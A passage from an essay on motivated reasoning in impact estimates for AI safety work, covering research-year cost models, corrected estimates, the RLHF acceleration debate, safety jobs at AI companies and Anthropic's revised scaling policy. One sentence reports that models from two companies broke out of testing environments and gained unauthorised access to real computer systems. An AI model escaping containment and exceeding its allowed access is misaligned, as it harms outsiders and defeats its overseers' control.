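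Another commenter suggested watching how an organisation's estimate changes when the organisation reviews it. The new figure should move toward the truth if the original error was honest, though perhaps only a little if people are attached to the old one, and toward the answer the staff want if they want a particular one. An outsider's re-analysis alone can't distinguish these cases, because it would come out lower in both.

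Plain forgetfulness can also push estimates up. Many inputs are fractions, such as the chance that nobody else would have done the work or the share of trainees who stay in the field, and leaving one out has the same effect as setting it to 1. Forgetting a counterfactual share of 30 percent, for example, makes the result 3.3 times too high. Zhang expected incompetence to produce mistakes in both directions, but omissions of this kind all raise the estimate. Analysts can also forget benefits, which lowers it. A reviewer could look for motive by checking whether the same analyst remembers these fractions when assessing a rival's work.

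### The Center for AI Safety scores its own programmes

The models that the Center for AI Safety commissioned in 2023 seem to count against Zhang's theory, because one of the Center's own programmes scored very badly. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which reports some of the results, defines it as a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works at peak productivity, does the research now, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

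Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's year counts as ten, and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth. For each participant, the models calculate:

seniority × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A programme's benefit is the difference it makes to the total for all participants. In the modellers' simple example, ten undergraduates each have a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, those who do would study adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring the discounts, each student adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 research years. The ten together add 11.6 research years for $200,000, or 58 per $1 million.

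The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
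| MLSS, a safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| *For comparison: a talented scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| *For comparison: a talented doctoral student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social's score is remarkably high. Its cost, at about $15 per person, implies about 350 attendees, roughly counting everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. To produce that score, each would have to add more than 0.4 of a research year on average. Many were professors, whom the model counts as ten scientists each, so a small change in what they study adds a lot to the estimate. Even so, the social supposedly adds nearly twice as much research as paying an exceptional scientist for a year, at about a hundredth of the cost. The modellers warned that socials don't scale up well, so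 a funder can't get 29,000 research years by spending $1 million on 190 of them.

These scores depend on how much each programme changed what participants went on to study, which nobody measured. The modellers asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and afterwards, then weighted each topic by how relevant the Center considered it.

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the modellers assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their research time on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system). The Center rates the relevance of trojan research at 10 and that of their other topics at 0.1, so the average is 5.05. The modellers then assumed that about 2 percent of the time spent on other topics moved to trojans after the competition, which raised the average to 5.15. The lasting benefit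 comes entirely from that increase of 0.1. A guess of 4 percent would have doubled the benefit, and probably no one can tell 2 percent from 4 by intuition.

A commenter asked how the modellers had estimated the number of people who changed direction because of the social and the workshop. The modellers explained their method and added that the ranking of these programmes didn't depend much on such guesses, because the assumed effects on people's research differed only about twofold between programmes, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold. The commenter still didn't know why the practitioners believed their numbers, and thought the method might help the Center turn its intuitions into decisions without being much use to anyone else. The commenter also pointed out that the ranking could change if workshops really changed a hundred times as many people's research as socials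 did, so the modellers' defence depends on the twofold estimate being right.

Readers of the student study also wanted to know which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's opinions. One asked how a single scientist could produce 84 research years in a year, and was told that in the model the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on something ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounts reduce to 84. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability figure in the published code and couldn't find it.

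The modellers had already acknowledged much of this. They described the assumptions as "first-pass guesses", mostly supplied second-hand after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency. They called their method for estimating changes in research topics unreliable and proposed comparing participants' research records with those of similar non-participants. They also said the results could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter.

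Only MLSS and Atlas scored below both comparison cases. MLSS was the Center's own course, but the Center had already replaced it with another that the modellers expected to be more cost-effective. A low score therefore threatened nobody's job and made the replacement look sensible. Atlas was run by others, who were too busy to discuss the inputs. The modellers leaned toward optimism where they were very unsure, and Atlas still came last. However, Atlas also had aims beyond safety research, which the models did not include.

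The modellers treated workshops and prizes as part of the Center's continuing work. The workshop and the prize competition both scored above the two comparison cases, and two hypothetical projects scored higher still. A cheaper workshop scored 7,000, and a prize for research on making AI systems averse to power scored 9,900, largely because the Center considers that topic ten times as relevant as trojans.

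Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but cheap events with many professors might really be good value, and the Center may have closed MLSS because it noticed that the course wasn't working. The low scores show that the Center was willing to publish an unflattering figure about its past, but not whether it would have done so for a programme it wanted to keep.

A commenter on Zhang's critique gave a similar example. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to effective altruists, decided after its early courses in 2012 that they were having little effect, and dropped large parts of the curriculum. It also ran a randomised trial with disappointing results, although the commenter doubted that the trial was the main reason for the change. The organisation was still doing this work when it got the bad news, so the example is better evidence that people can reach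 an unwelcome conclusion about their own projects.

### Estimates that came down

Zhang's clearest example of a re-analysis that produced a lower estimate involves the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on ways to feed people if a catastrophe destroys harvests. ALLFED published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness, and an independent reviewer got noticeably lower numbers. Zhang considered this consistent with motivated reasoning.

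The reviewer still thought ALLFED's impact was fairly large, and he said the organisation wasn't "uniquely terrible, but rather uniquely transparent". He called his own review shallow, though Zhang had described it as moderately rigorous. A shallow review can be wrong in either direction, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The case is useful mainly because ALLFED gave the reviewer something to check.

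80,000 Hours had to lower some of its claims about its effect on people's careers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people whose career changes 80,000 Hours had rated most valuable in its 2018 review. She asked in more detail what they would have done without the organisation, and some described its role as significantly smaller than it had claimed.

Wishful thinking by 80,000 Hours staff could explain why Cotra's follow-up gave lower estimates. So could politeness, since people may give an organisation more credit when it asks them directly. But Cotra checked cases from the top of a list. If 80,000 Hours made honest errors about hundreds of people, the changes it ranked highest would include many of its largest overestimates, and a follow-up would lower them. To find out whether the staff's estimates were too high in general, she would also have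 had to question people further down the list.

Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out safety research. In the comments, the assessment's author tried converting the camp's results into the Center for AI Safety's units. At $30,000 per new researcher, and assuming ten research years each, the camp would produce 333 research years per $1 million. The author thought this was similar to the Center's score for MLSS, which was in fact 19.

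Another commenter replied that 333 was far too high by the Center's own rules. The models value an engineer at only a tenth of a scientist, and the camp trains both. They also discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay, so even an endless career adds up to only five years of present-day research:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5

Ten years come to about 4.5. The author recalculated with this figure, assuming that half of the new researchers became scientists and ignoring the engineers, and got about 75 per $1 million. If people took three years to enter the field, the result would halve again, to about 38.

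The estimate therefore fell almost ninefold during a short, friendly exchange. The exchange shows little sign of motivated reasoning, since the author made a quick comparison using an unfamiliar model, left out some fractions and added them when someone pointed them out. Much of the fall comes from the 20 percent discount, which is a judgement. Someone who expects safety research to become more valuable as AI advances would reject the discount and keep a higher figure.

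Jordan Taylor's 2022 career estimate fell for similar reasons, including the correction for marginal impact described in the first section. The commenter who had asked for that correction expected the results to be similar but a bit smaller.

A different reader objected to the most favourable column in Taylor's table, which divided the credit among only 100 researchers over the next 20 years. The field already had more than that, and Taylor agreed that the number should change. The field has since grown, and *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* cites a 2025 count of about 1,100 people. Using 1,100 instead of 100 divides that column's result by eleven.

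Taylor was open about wanting to commit to a safety career without reconsidering it every day. One purpose of the table was to find out how far Taylor's opinions would have to change before the career stopped looking extremely valuable, and they would have to change a great deal. Wanting to settle the decision gave Taylor a reason not to look for missing fractions. But people without such a reason also commonly confuse the average with the margin, and Taylor readily accepted both corrections.

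### The student's estimate, which went up

The only clear upward correction was to the student's April 2026 estimate. The post said the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.75 percent, but the group's figure was 25 percent. The Samotsvety member who noticed the error said that 0.75 percent was lower than any individual member's forecast.

The student had estimated that a safety career was worth about $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell, a figure proportional to the risk. Raising the risk to 25 percent, with everything else unchanged, brings it to about $170 million a year. The member's separate estimate roughly matched what the student's spreadsheet gave with the corrected figure. He thought the post's main conclusion still held, with the numbers now more favourable to safety work.

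But the student was aiming for a sceptical estimate. The post also cites forecasters with strong records, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and specialists, who put it at 3 percent. The student noted that 0.75 percent lies between these two. Someone looking for a cautious figure would be unlikely to choose Samotsvety's forecast after learning that it was 25 percent. Using the specialists' figure would raise the result to about $20 million a year, and the forecasters' figure would halve it to about $2.5 million.

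The member also found that the post cited a forecast from January 2026 of when AI would match human abilities, but the group had made no such forecast. Its actual forecast dated from January 2023. The student concluded that other numbers were probably wrong as well and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

At least one more figure looks wrong. Lowering the assumed effect of research from 5 to 3 percent per doubling of effort should cut the result by about two-fifths, from $5.1 million to roughly $3 million. The post gives $1 million, which is too low even if the student had already lowered the risk to 0.38 percent. This error, like the larger one, made safety work look less valuable. Commenters also pointed out that the estimate left out the chance that safety research does harm, which made the work look more valuable.

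The student wanted to persuade sceptical friends, and a low number that still favours safety work would be more convincing to them than a high one. An author with this aim might check a surprisingly low input less carefully than a surprisingly high one. If so, even the upward correction would fit a broader version of Zhang's theory, in which errors favour whatever the author is trying to show. But a theory that fits corrections in both directions is hard to test unless someone records each author's aim before looking at the errors.

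### Low and high estimates from people with less at stake

Zhang had written that, as far as he knew, organisations almost never conclude from their own analyses that their work isn't worth the money. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which still made many such analyses internally, replied that AI projects often looked nearly as likely to do harm as good. This contrast is what one would expect if motive matters, because a funder can turn a project down and back another, while a project's staff may lose their jobs if the answer is no. The reply also shows that someone can believe AI risk is important without rating every AI project highly. However, it describes the grantmaker's overall impression, and outsiders can't check the analyses behind it.

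Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had even less reason to favour safety work. He wrote that the question of how much to spend on AI's existential risk at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics. Yet in the baseline case of his March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, a figure few safety organisations would ask for. He told Gilson that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

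If insiders' hopes were the only reason safety work looked valuable, an outsider like Jones should have found much less value in it. His estimate is a limited test of this because he had no measurement of how well the spending works. He assumed that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. He was also estimating what a whole country should spend, and a country could be spending far too little on safety even if a particular training course achieves nothing.

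The draft's arithmetic also appears to mix two units of time. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 0.6 of a year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, more than two and a half times that value. This is probably because he counts the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of the spending in ten-year periods.

If both are in years, the first dollar spent in Jones's baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending would begin to pay for itself at a risk of about 2.4 percent, compared with his baseline of 1 percent. Many people put the risk higher than that, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers with a median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. He also leaves out future generations, who would add to the benefits. Large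 spending could therefore still be justified, but the case for it would depend much more on how high the risk is.

Forum readers soon used Jones's result to argue for more funding. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) compared Jones's range of about 1 to 8 percent of American GDP with worldwide safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024. On this comparison, the United States alone should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

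A reader replied that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities that GiveWell recommends save one for about $5,000. A donor willing to pay $10 million to save one life could save 2,000 through those charities. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the $10 million figure and count only American lives. Jones's estimate can therefore justify government spending without showing that a donor should choose safety research over malaria nets.

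### Counting the corrections

Five of these cases involve someone correcting an estimate or a claim about impact after its author had made it.

| Estimate | Who prompted the correction | Direction | A likely explanation other than motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLFED's cost-effectiveness | An unconnected reviewer | Down | Reviewer's own uncertainty |
| 80,000 Hours' career changes | A researcher at a funder | Down | Checking only the top cases |
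| AI Safety Camp in research years | A commenter | Down, almost ninefold | Forgotten fractions |
| Taylor's safety career | Two commenters | Down | Confusing average with marginal impact |
| The student's safety career | A member of the forecasting group | Up, 33-fold for the risk | Careless checking of sources |

Four of the five corrected estimates went down, as Zhang's theory predicts. But if corrections were equally likely to go either way, at least four of five would go down about 19 percent of the time. The one upward correction was the largest of those with a clear size. The count excludes the Center's models, the grantmaker's comment and Jones's paper because none of them involved a published revision of an earlier figure.

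Even a lopsided count would be weak evidence, because these cases weren't chosen at random. Zhang picked ALLFED and 80,000 Hours to illustrate his argument, and he later agreed with a commenter that selection bias affected his evidence. The other three cases come from forum threads, where people correct whatever they happen to notice. Very high estimates are more likely than unremarkable ones to attract sceptical readers, and readers who check a figure and find it correct may not comment. Organisations' unpublished estimates don't appear at all. ALLFED and 80,000 Hours also work on much more than AI, so only three of the cases are specifically about AI safety.

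Zhang thought someone should review all of the movement's impact assessments, or a representative sample, and record the direction of the errors. If 70 percent of errors favoured the organisation, a reviewer would need a random sample of about 50 to have a good chance of telling that apart from an even split. The sample would also have to include projects that didn't go ahead, to allow for the optimizer's curse. Open Philanthropy's files could supply some of these. Zhang agreed with another commenter that publishing part of the files would help, but accepted that they might be too costly to prepare or contain too much sensitive information.

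## Costs that a favourable estimate leaves out

A reviewer who checks every number in an estimate can still miss a cost that the analyst left out. The usual formula for safety work includes the share of the risk the work removes, but not any risk it adds or what the same people could have done elsewhere. An analyst who already likes the answer has little reason to look for these costs.

### Subtracting the harm

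Suppose a research project makes AI systems easier to control, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.010 percentage points. It also makes the systems more useful, so companies build dangerous ones sooner, which raises the probability by 0.008 points. The net benefit is 0.002 points, but an analyst who forgets the harm would report a benefit five times as large.

Entering the harm corrects that mistake, but it also makes the answer much easier to shade. If the analyst sets the benefit 15 percent too high and the harm 15 percent too low, the net benefit becomes 0.0115 − 0.0068, or 0.0047 points, more than double the true figure. A critic who shades both inputs by 15 percent the other way gets 0.0085 − 0.0092, or −0.0007, and concludes that the project does harm. The problem is much smaller when the harm is small:

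| Risk removed | Risk added | Net benefit | Both shaded 15% in the project's favour | Both shaded 15% against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0115 | 0.0085 |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.0081 | 0.0039 |
| 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0047 | −0.0007 |

The percentage error in the answer equals the percentage shading times (risk removed + risk added) ÷ (risk removed − risk added). In the last row this multiplier is 9, so shading of 15 percent produces an error of 135 percent, and a critic needs to shade by only about 11 percent to make the project look harmful. If an analyst only multiplies the inputs together, shading them can greatly exaggerate a benefit but can't make a harmful project look good.

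The log-scale discount for selection doesn't work here either, because a harmful project has a negative value and negative numbers have no logarithm. A funder who thinks a project might do harm needs a scale that includes negative values.

### What else the people and money could do

The director's course costs $1 million and, on the neutral guesses, saves 225 lives. Charities that save a life for $5,000 would save 200 with the same money, so funding the course instead saves only 25 more. Suppose the graduates would otherwise have kept their old jobs and given those charities $200,000. That would have saved another 40 lives, so the course would save 15 fewer lives than the alternative. Dividing the course's benefits by its budget leaves out this loss, because the budget doesn't include the donations the graduates would have made.

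Karnofsky, who argued in 2011 for discounting rough estimates, joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that the policy pushed the company to guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), especially by limiting how fast data can leave its network. He worries that this took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

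He is also unsure whether stopping people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons was worth the effort, although he thinks the company did it well. He gives no figures for either case, so readers can't tell how large the loss was.

### When safety research makes a release more likely

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that safety research can raise the risk of catastrophe by making a dangerous system worth releasing. Companies have reason to hold such a system back because customers won't buy, for example, a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and because the developers don't want to die. Research that fixes the visible failures weakens both reasons. Companies also accept more risk than the rest of the world would want, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

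Suppose a company releases a system only if it estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 5 percent. Its new system has a 20 percent chance of causing one, so the company doesn't release it. Safety researchers then lower the chance to 4 percent, and the company releases it. The researchers can truthfully claim that they cut the system's risk to a fifth, but the world's risk from the system has risen from zero to 4 percent. If a less cautious company would have released the system anyway, the same research lowers the world's risk from 20 percent to 4 percent. An analyst therefore can't tell whether the research helped without guessing what companies would have done without it.

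On the contributor's account, the harm also depends on how AI systems fail and how hard the problem is. If systems seem safe until a sudden jump in ability, early research may make weak systems profitable and reassure people too soon, without preventing the failure that matters. If failures get worse gradually, almost any safety research reduces the damage. When a solution is very far off, a little more research barely raises the chance of success but can still encourage a release.

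Finally, the value of the work depends on who would otherwise do it. Companies already want to stop their chatbots making racist remarks, so an altruist who works on this may add little safety research and mainly help the companies move faster. Companies have less reason to fund abstract theory that any competitor could use, so theorists add more. But if a theory turned out to be the last missing piece of a dangerous product, its author could do more harm than the altruist who worked on chatbots, because no company would have developed the theory.

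The contributor put no numbers on these conditions but still favoured continuing the research while its value is uncertain, arguing that stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A commenter thought the opposite was often true, because people who earn their living from a programme resist closing it and outsiders may lack the expertise to judge it. This objection seems right for a field with so little feedback, and it weakens the case for continuing by default.

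### The dispute over learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare an AI system's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the system to give answers that this model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 as safety research. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in late 2022.

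In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers make little progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. Building real systems also lets researchers test their predictions about how the systems will fail. On the concern that RLHF gives false reassurance, he doubted that it hides problems people would otherwise solve properly, since developers without it would try many cruder fixes first.

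He also estimated the harm, which defenders of a project seldom do. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

A critic in the comments thought the harm was much larger. He believed ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano called this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had impressed people because it was free and easy to talk to, and because few of them had noticed how good language models already were. In his view, training it to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect.

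Part of the disagreement was about what to count as AI investment. The critic was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into the most advanced AI and expected Google and Microsoft to race each other.

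A gap this large can change the conclusion about whether the research did any good. Suppose RLHF caused half of ChatGPT's effect (the critic thought at least half), and the safety benefits of the research were worth three extra weeks of preparation. The research helped overall if it lost half a week to two weeks of preparation time, as Christiano's figures imply, but did harm if it lost four to eight weeks, as the critic's imply. Neither of them had a way to measure the lost time.

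Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it later, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the commenter's argument fails, but it is easy to make the related mistake of discounting only the harm for what would have happened anyway. Suppose only 30 percent of a project's effects would not have happened otherwise. In the example above, applying this share to both the benefit and the harm gives a net benefit of 0.0006 points. Applying it only to the harm gives 0.0076, nearly 13 times as much.

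The critic recalled that defenders of RLHF had earlier told him it might well not be developed without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop it. He also conceded that the follow-up research he had hoped RLHF would enable needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited. This lowers the benefit, and he considered it the most compelling argument against the work's value.

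The debate continued when Microsoft released a chatbot that was hostile to some users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Relying on that guess, the critic thought the chatbot's behaviour showed that RLHF could decide whether a product sells. Someone else replied that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. By 2024, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that RLHF had helped people control AI systems and had arguably sped up the field. It guessed that much alignment research still lowers risk overall, but acknowledged that people strongly disagree about which research does.

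### Safety jobs at AI companies

Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company may contribute to all of these costs and may also improve the company's reputation, since colleagues and regulators may trust it more if people they respect work there. Applicants may come for the safety work and end up doing something else. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) mentions companies that encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other jobs.

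The companies argue that careful developers need to stay among those with the most capable systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic also claims to influence its competitors. Its announcement of the policy's third version (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require such documents.

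80,000 Hours accepts part of this case. Its advice, last substantially updated in August 2024, is that "it's complicated". Safety staff at a company can use stronger models and more computing power than most outsiders, and can talk to the people who build the systems. It therefore recommends considering jobs that directly reduce catastrophic risk, such as alignment research and information security. It advises against most other jobs, including marketing and making models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, wrote that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about such work.

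According to the advice, it is also no excuse that someone else would take the job. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the successful applicant will probably do more harm than the runner-up would.

Critics doubt that even the safety jobs do much good. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. Even if the researcher discovers something important, a contract may prevent them from sharing it outside the company.

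The critics also point out that the companies' argument is convenient for the people who profit from it. An engineer with a large job offer would like to believe that the best-paid job is also the best place to reduce the danger. Once she has joined, part of her pay may depend on staying for several years, and most of her colleagues will believe in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives employees who own shares another reason to want their company to succeed. Every developer can also claim that it has to keep competing because it is more careful than its competitors, but this can't be true of all of them.

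None of this shows that the argument is wrong. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character. He still thought the danger was substantial and supported restraint in AI development when he took the job, so he can't have decided to take it by persuading himself that AI is safe. But he could have overestimated how much his work there would help.

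Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong discussed whether people in Carlsmith's position should accept shares. One thought it especially important for him to avoid conflicts of interest, since people might later need to trust his judgement. The counterargument was that a warning is more convincing from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. This fits the earlier calculation about interested testimony, but the added credibility helps only if the person gives the warning.

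Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, because he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. That summer, both had disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, so the costs of testing can include harm to outsiders. Coxon has worked at both companies, but he is one person, and people who distrust a company tend to leave it while those who trust it tend to stay. Silence from former employees isn't reassuring, because until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement.

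### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker.

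Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable states.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives another reason for it that involves motivated reasoning. The old policy would have required a very damaging pause if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wished it weren't under that pressure.

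This evidence is unusually direct, because Karnofsky describes a motive acting on risk assessments that he worked on himself. It also supports a change he had wanted for about a year. Removing the penalty should make it easier for staff to report a high risk, as he argues, but it also means that a high figure no longer automatically stops anything. Instead, the company has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A small bias in either estimate can reverse the answer, and the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision.

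An analyst who had counted Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause as a benefit of working there would have needed to include the chance that the company would drop it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company now relies on arguments that it judges to be reasonable itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy.

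The new policy also lets Anthropic consider how much risk it adds to what other developers would cause anyway. Suppose five developers together create a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and the risk would fall to 1.9 percent if any one stopped. Each can correctly say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points. Those five additions total 0.5 points, so no developer takes responsibility for the other 1.5. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when the total risk is high, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on this argument.

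Outsiders can check some of the claims in this dispute, but usually not the part that determines whether a safety job does more good than harm:

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs the strongest models | Which models the published research used | Whether unpublished research was useful, and whether weaker models would have been enough |
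| A careful developer influences others | When other companies and governments adopted similar rules | Whether they would have done so anyway |
| The policy led to better safeguards | Whether people can get past the safeguards | Whether Anthropic would have built them without the policy |
| Pausing alone would make the world less safe | How close competitors' released models are | How competitors and governments would respond |
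| Staff will object if the company becomes reckless | Public warnings and resignations | How many staff have doubts but stay silent |

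## Writing the estimate down in advance

People in effective altruism disagree about whether putting numbers on a project guards against wishful thinking or just makes it more persuasive. On the movement's forum, one reader argued that expected-value calculations are useful largely because they can overrule intuition, for example when a donor feels drawn to one charity and the calculation favours another. The writer replied that this protection was weak because many of the inputs are beliefs. Someone who already wants a funder to be more transparent will probably assume that it makes many bad grants, and the calculation will then favour transparency. Another reader pointed out that the analyst also chooses which projects to compare and which consequences to count.

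Zhang thinks that motivated reasoning inflates estimates across effective altruism, but he still prefers numbers because he thinks it is even easier to lie without them. By 2021 effective altruists had largely stopped making explicit cost-effectiveness estimates outside global health. Zhang was suspicious of the reasons they gave, which he wouldn't accept from an ordinary charity.

The corrections described earlier support him. A forecaster could correct the student's estimate of 0.75 percent because the student had given a number. If the post had called the risk "small but worrying", the forecaster would have had nothing to correct. But writing down the number only helped a reader find the mistake, and didn't stop the student from making it. Writing down a number can restrain its author only if she does it before she knows how the project turned out.

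### A course with a stopping rule

Suppose the director plans a shorter, 30-place course that will cost $300,000 (all figures are invented). Before it starts, she predicts that 12 graduates will be working in safety after two years and that a third of them will be there because of the course. To estimate that share, she will follow up 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place. She also writes a stopping rule to close the course if each additional researcher costs more than $150,000.

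Two years later, 6 of the 30 graduates (20 percent) work in safety, but so do 9 of the 60 applicants who missed a place (15 percent). So about 4.5 of the 6 graduates would probably be working in safety anyway.

| | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates working in safety | 12 | 6 |
| Share there because of the course | A third | A quarter |
| Additional researchers | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cost of each additional researcher | $75,000 | $200,000 |

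She closes the course. Without the record, she could have divided the cost by all six graduates and reported $50,000 each, which sounds better than her prediction even though the course did much worse. She could also have switched to a survey of how much students liked the teaching, or given the graduates another year to find jobs. Any of these might be reasonable, but with the record, her funder can see that she thought of it only after the result came in.

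A record can also limit how long she searches for an answer. Suppose the benefits of a course of action exactly equal its costs, so that an honest analysis has an even chance of favouring it. If she does up to four independent analyses and stops at the first favourable one, she will get a favourable answer about 94 percent of the time. She can avoid this by writing down in advance how many analyses she will do and how she will combine them.

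The record doesn't protect against inputs that she skewed before making it. Her limit of $150,000 depends on what a researcher is worth, which depends on her guess of how much of the risk a researcher removes. If she had doubled that guess beforehand, the limit would have been $300,000 and the course would have passed.

With so few people, chance also affects the result. Even if she could count additional researchers perfectly, a course that produces four on average would close about 8 percent of the time because it produced fewer than two. A poor course that produces one on average would stay open about 26 percent of the time. She would need several years of results to apply the rule with much confidence.

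A stopping rule also gives people a new motive to conclude that they don't have to stop, as Karnofsky found with Anthropic's old promise to pause. The director would be tempted to count a graduate who tests ordinary software at an AI company as a safety researcher, so she should define "safety researcher" before the course begins.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

A drug trial can measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else. If researchers test 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will find at least one "significant" difference 64 percent of the time even when the drug does nothing. Preregistration is meant to stop them from deciding afterwards that the measure showing a difference was the one they cared about.

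*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8 percent) did. All of the later trials had registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so the success rate might hardly have fallen if researchers had still been free to choose their measure afterwards.

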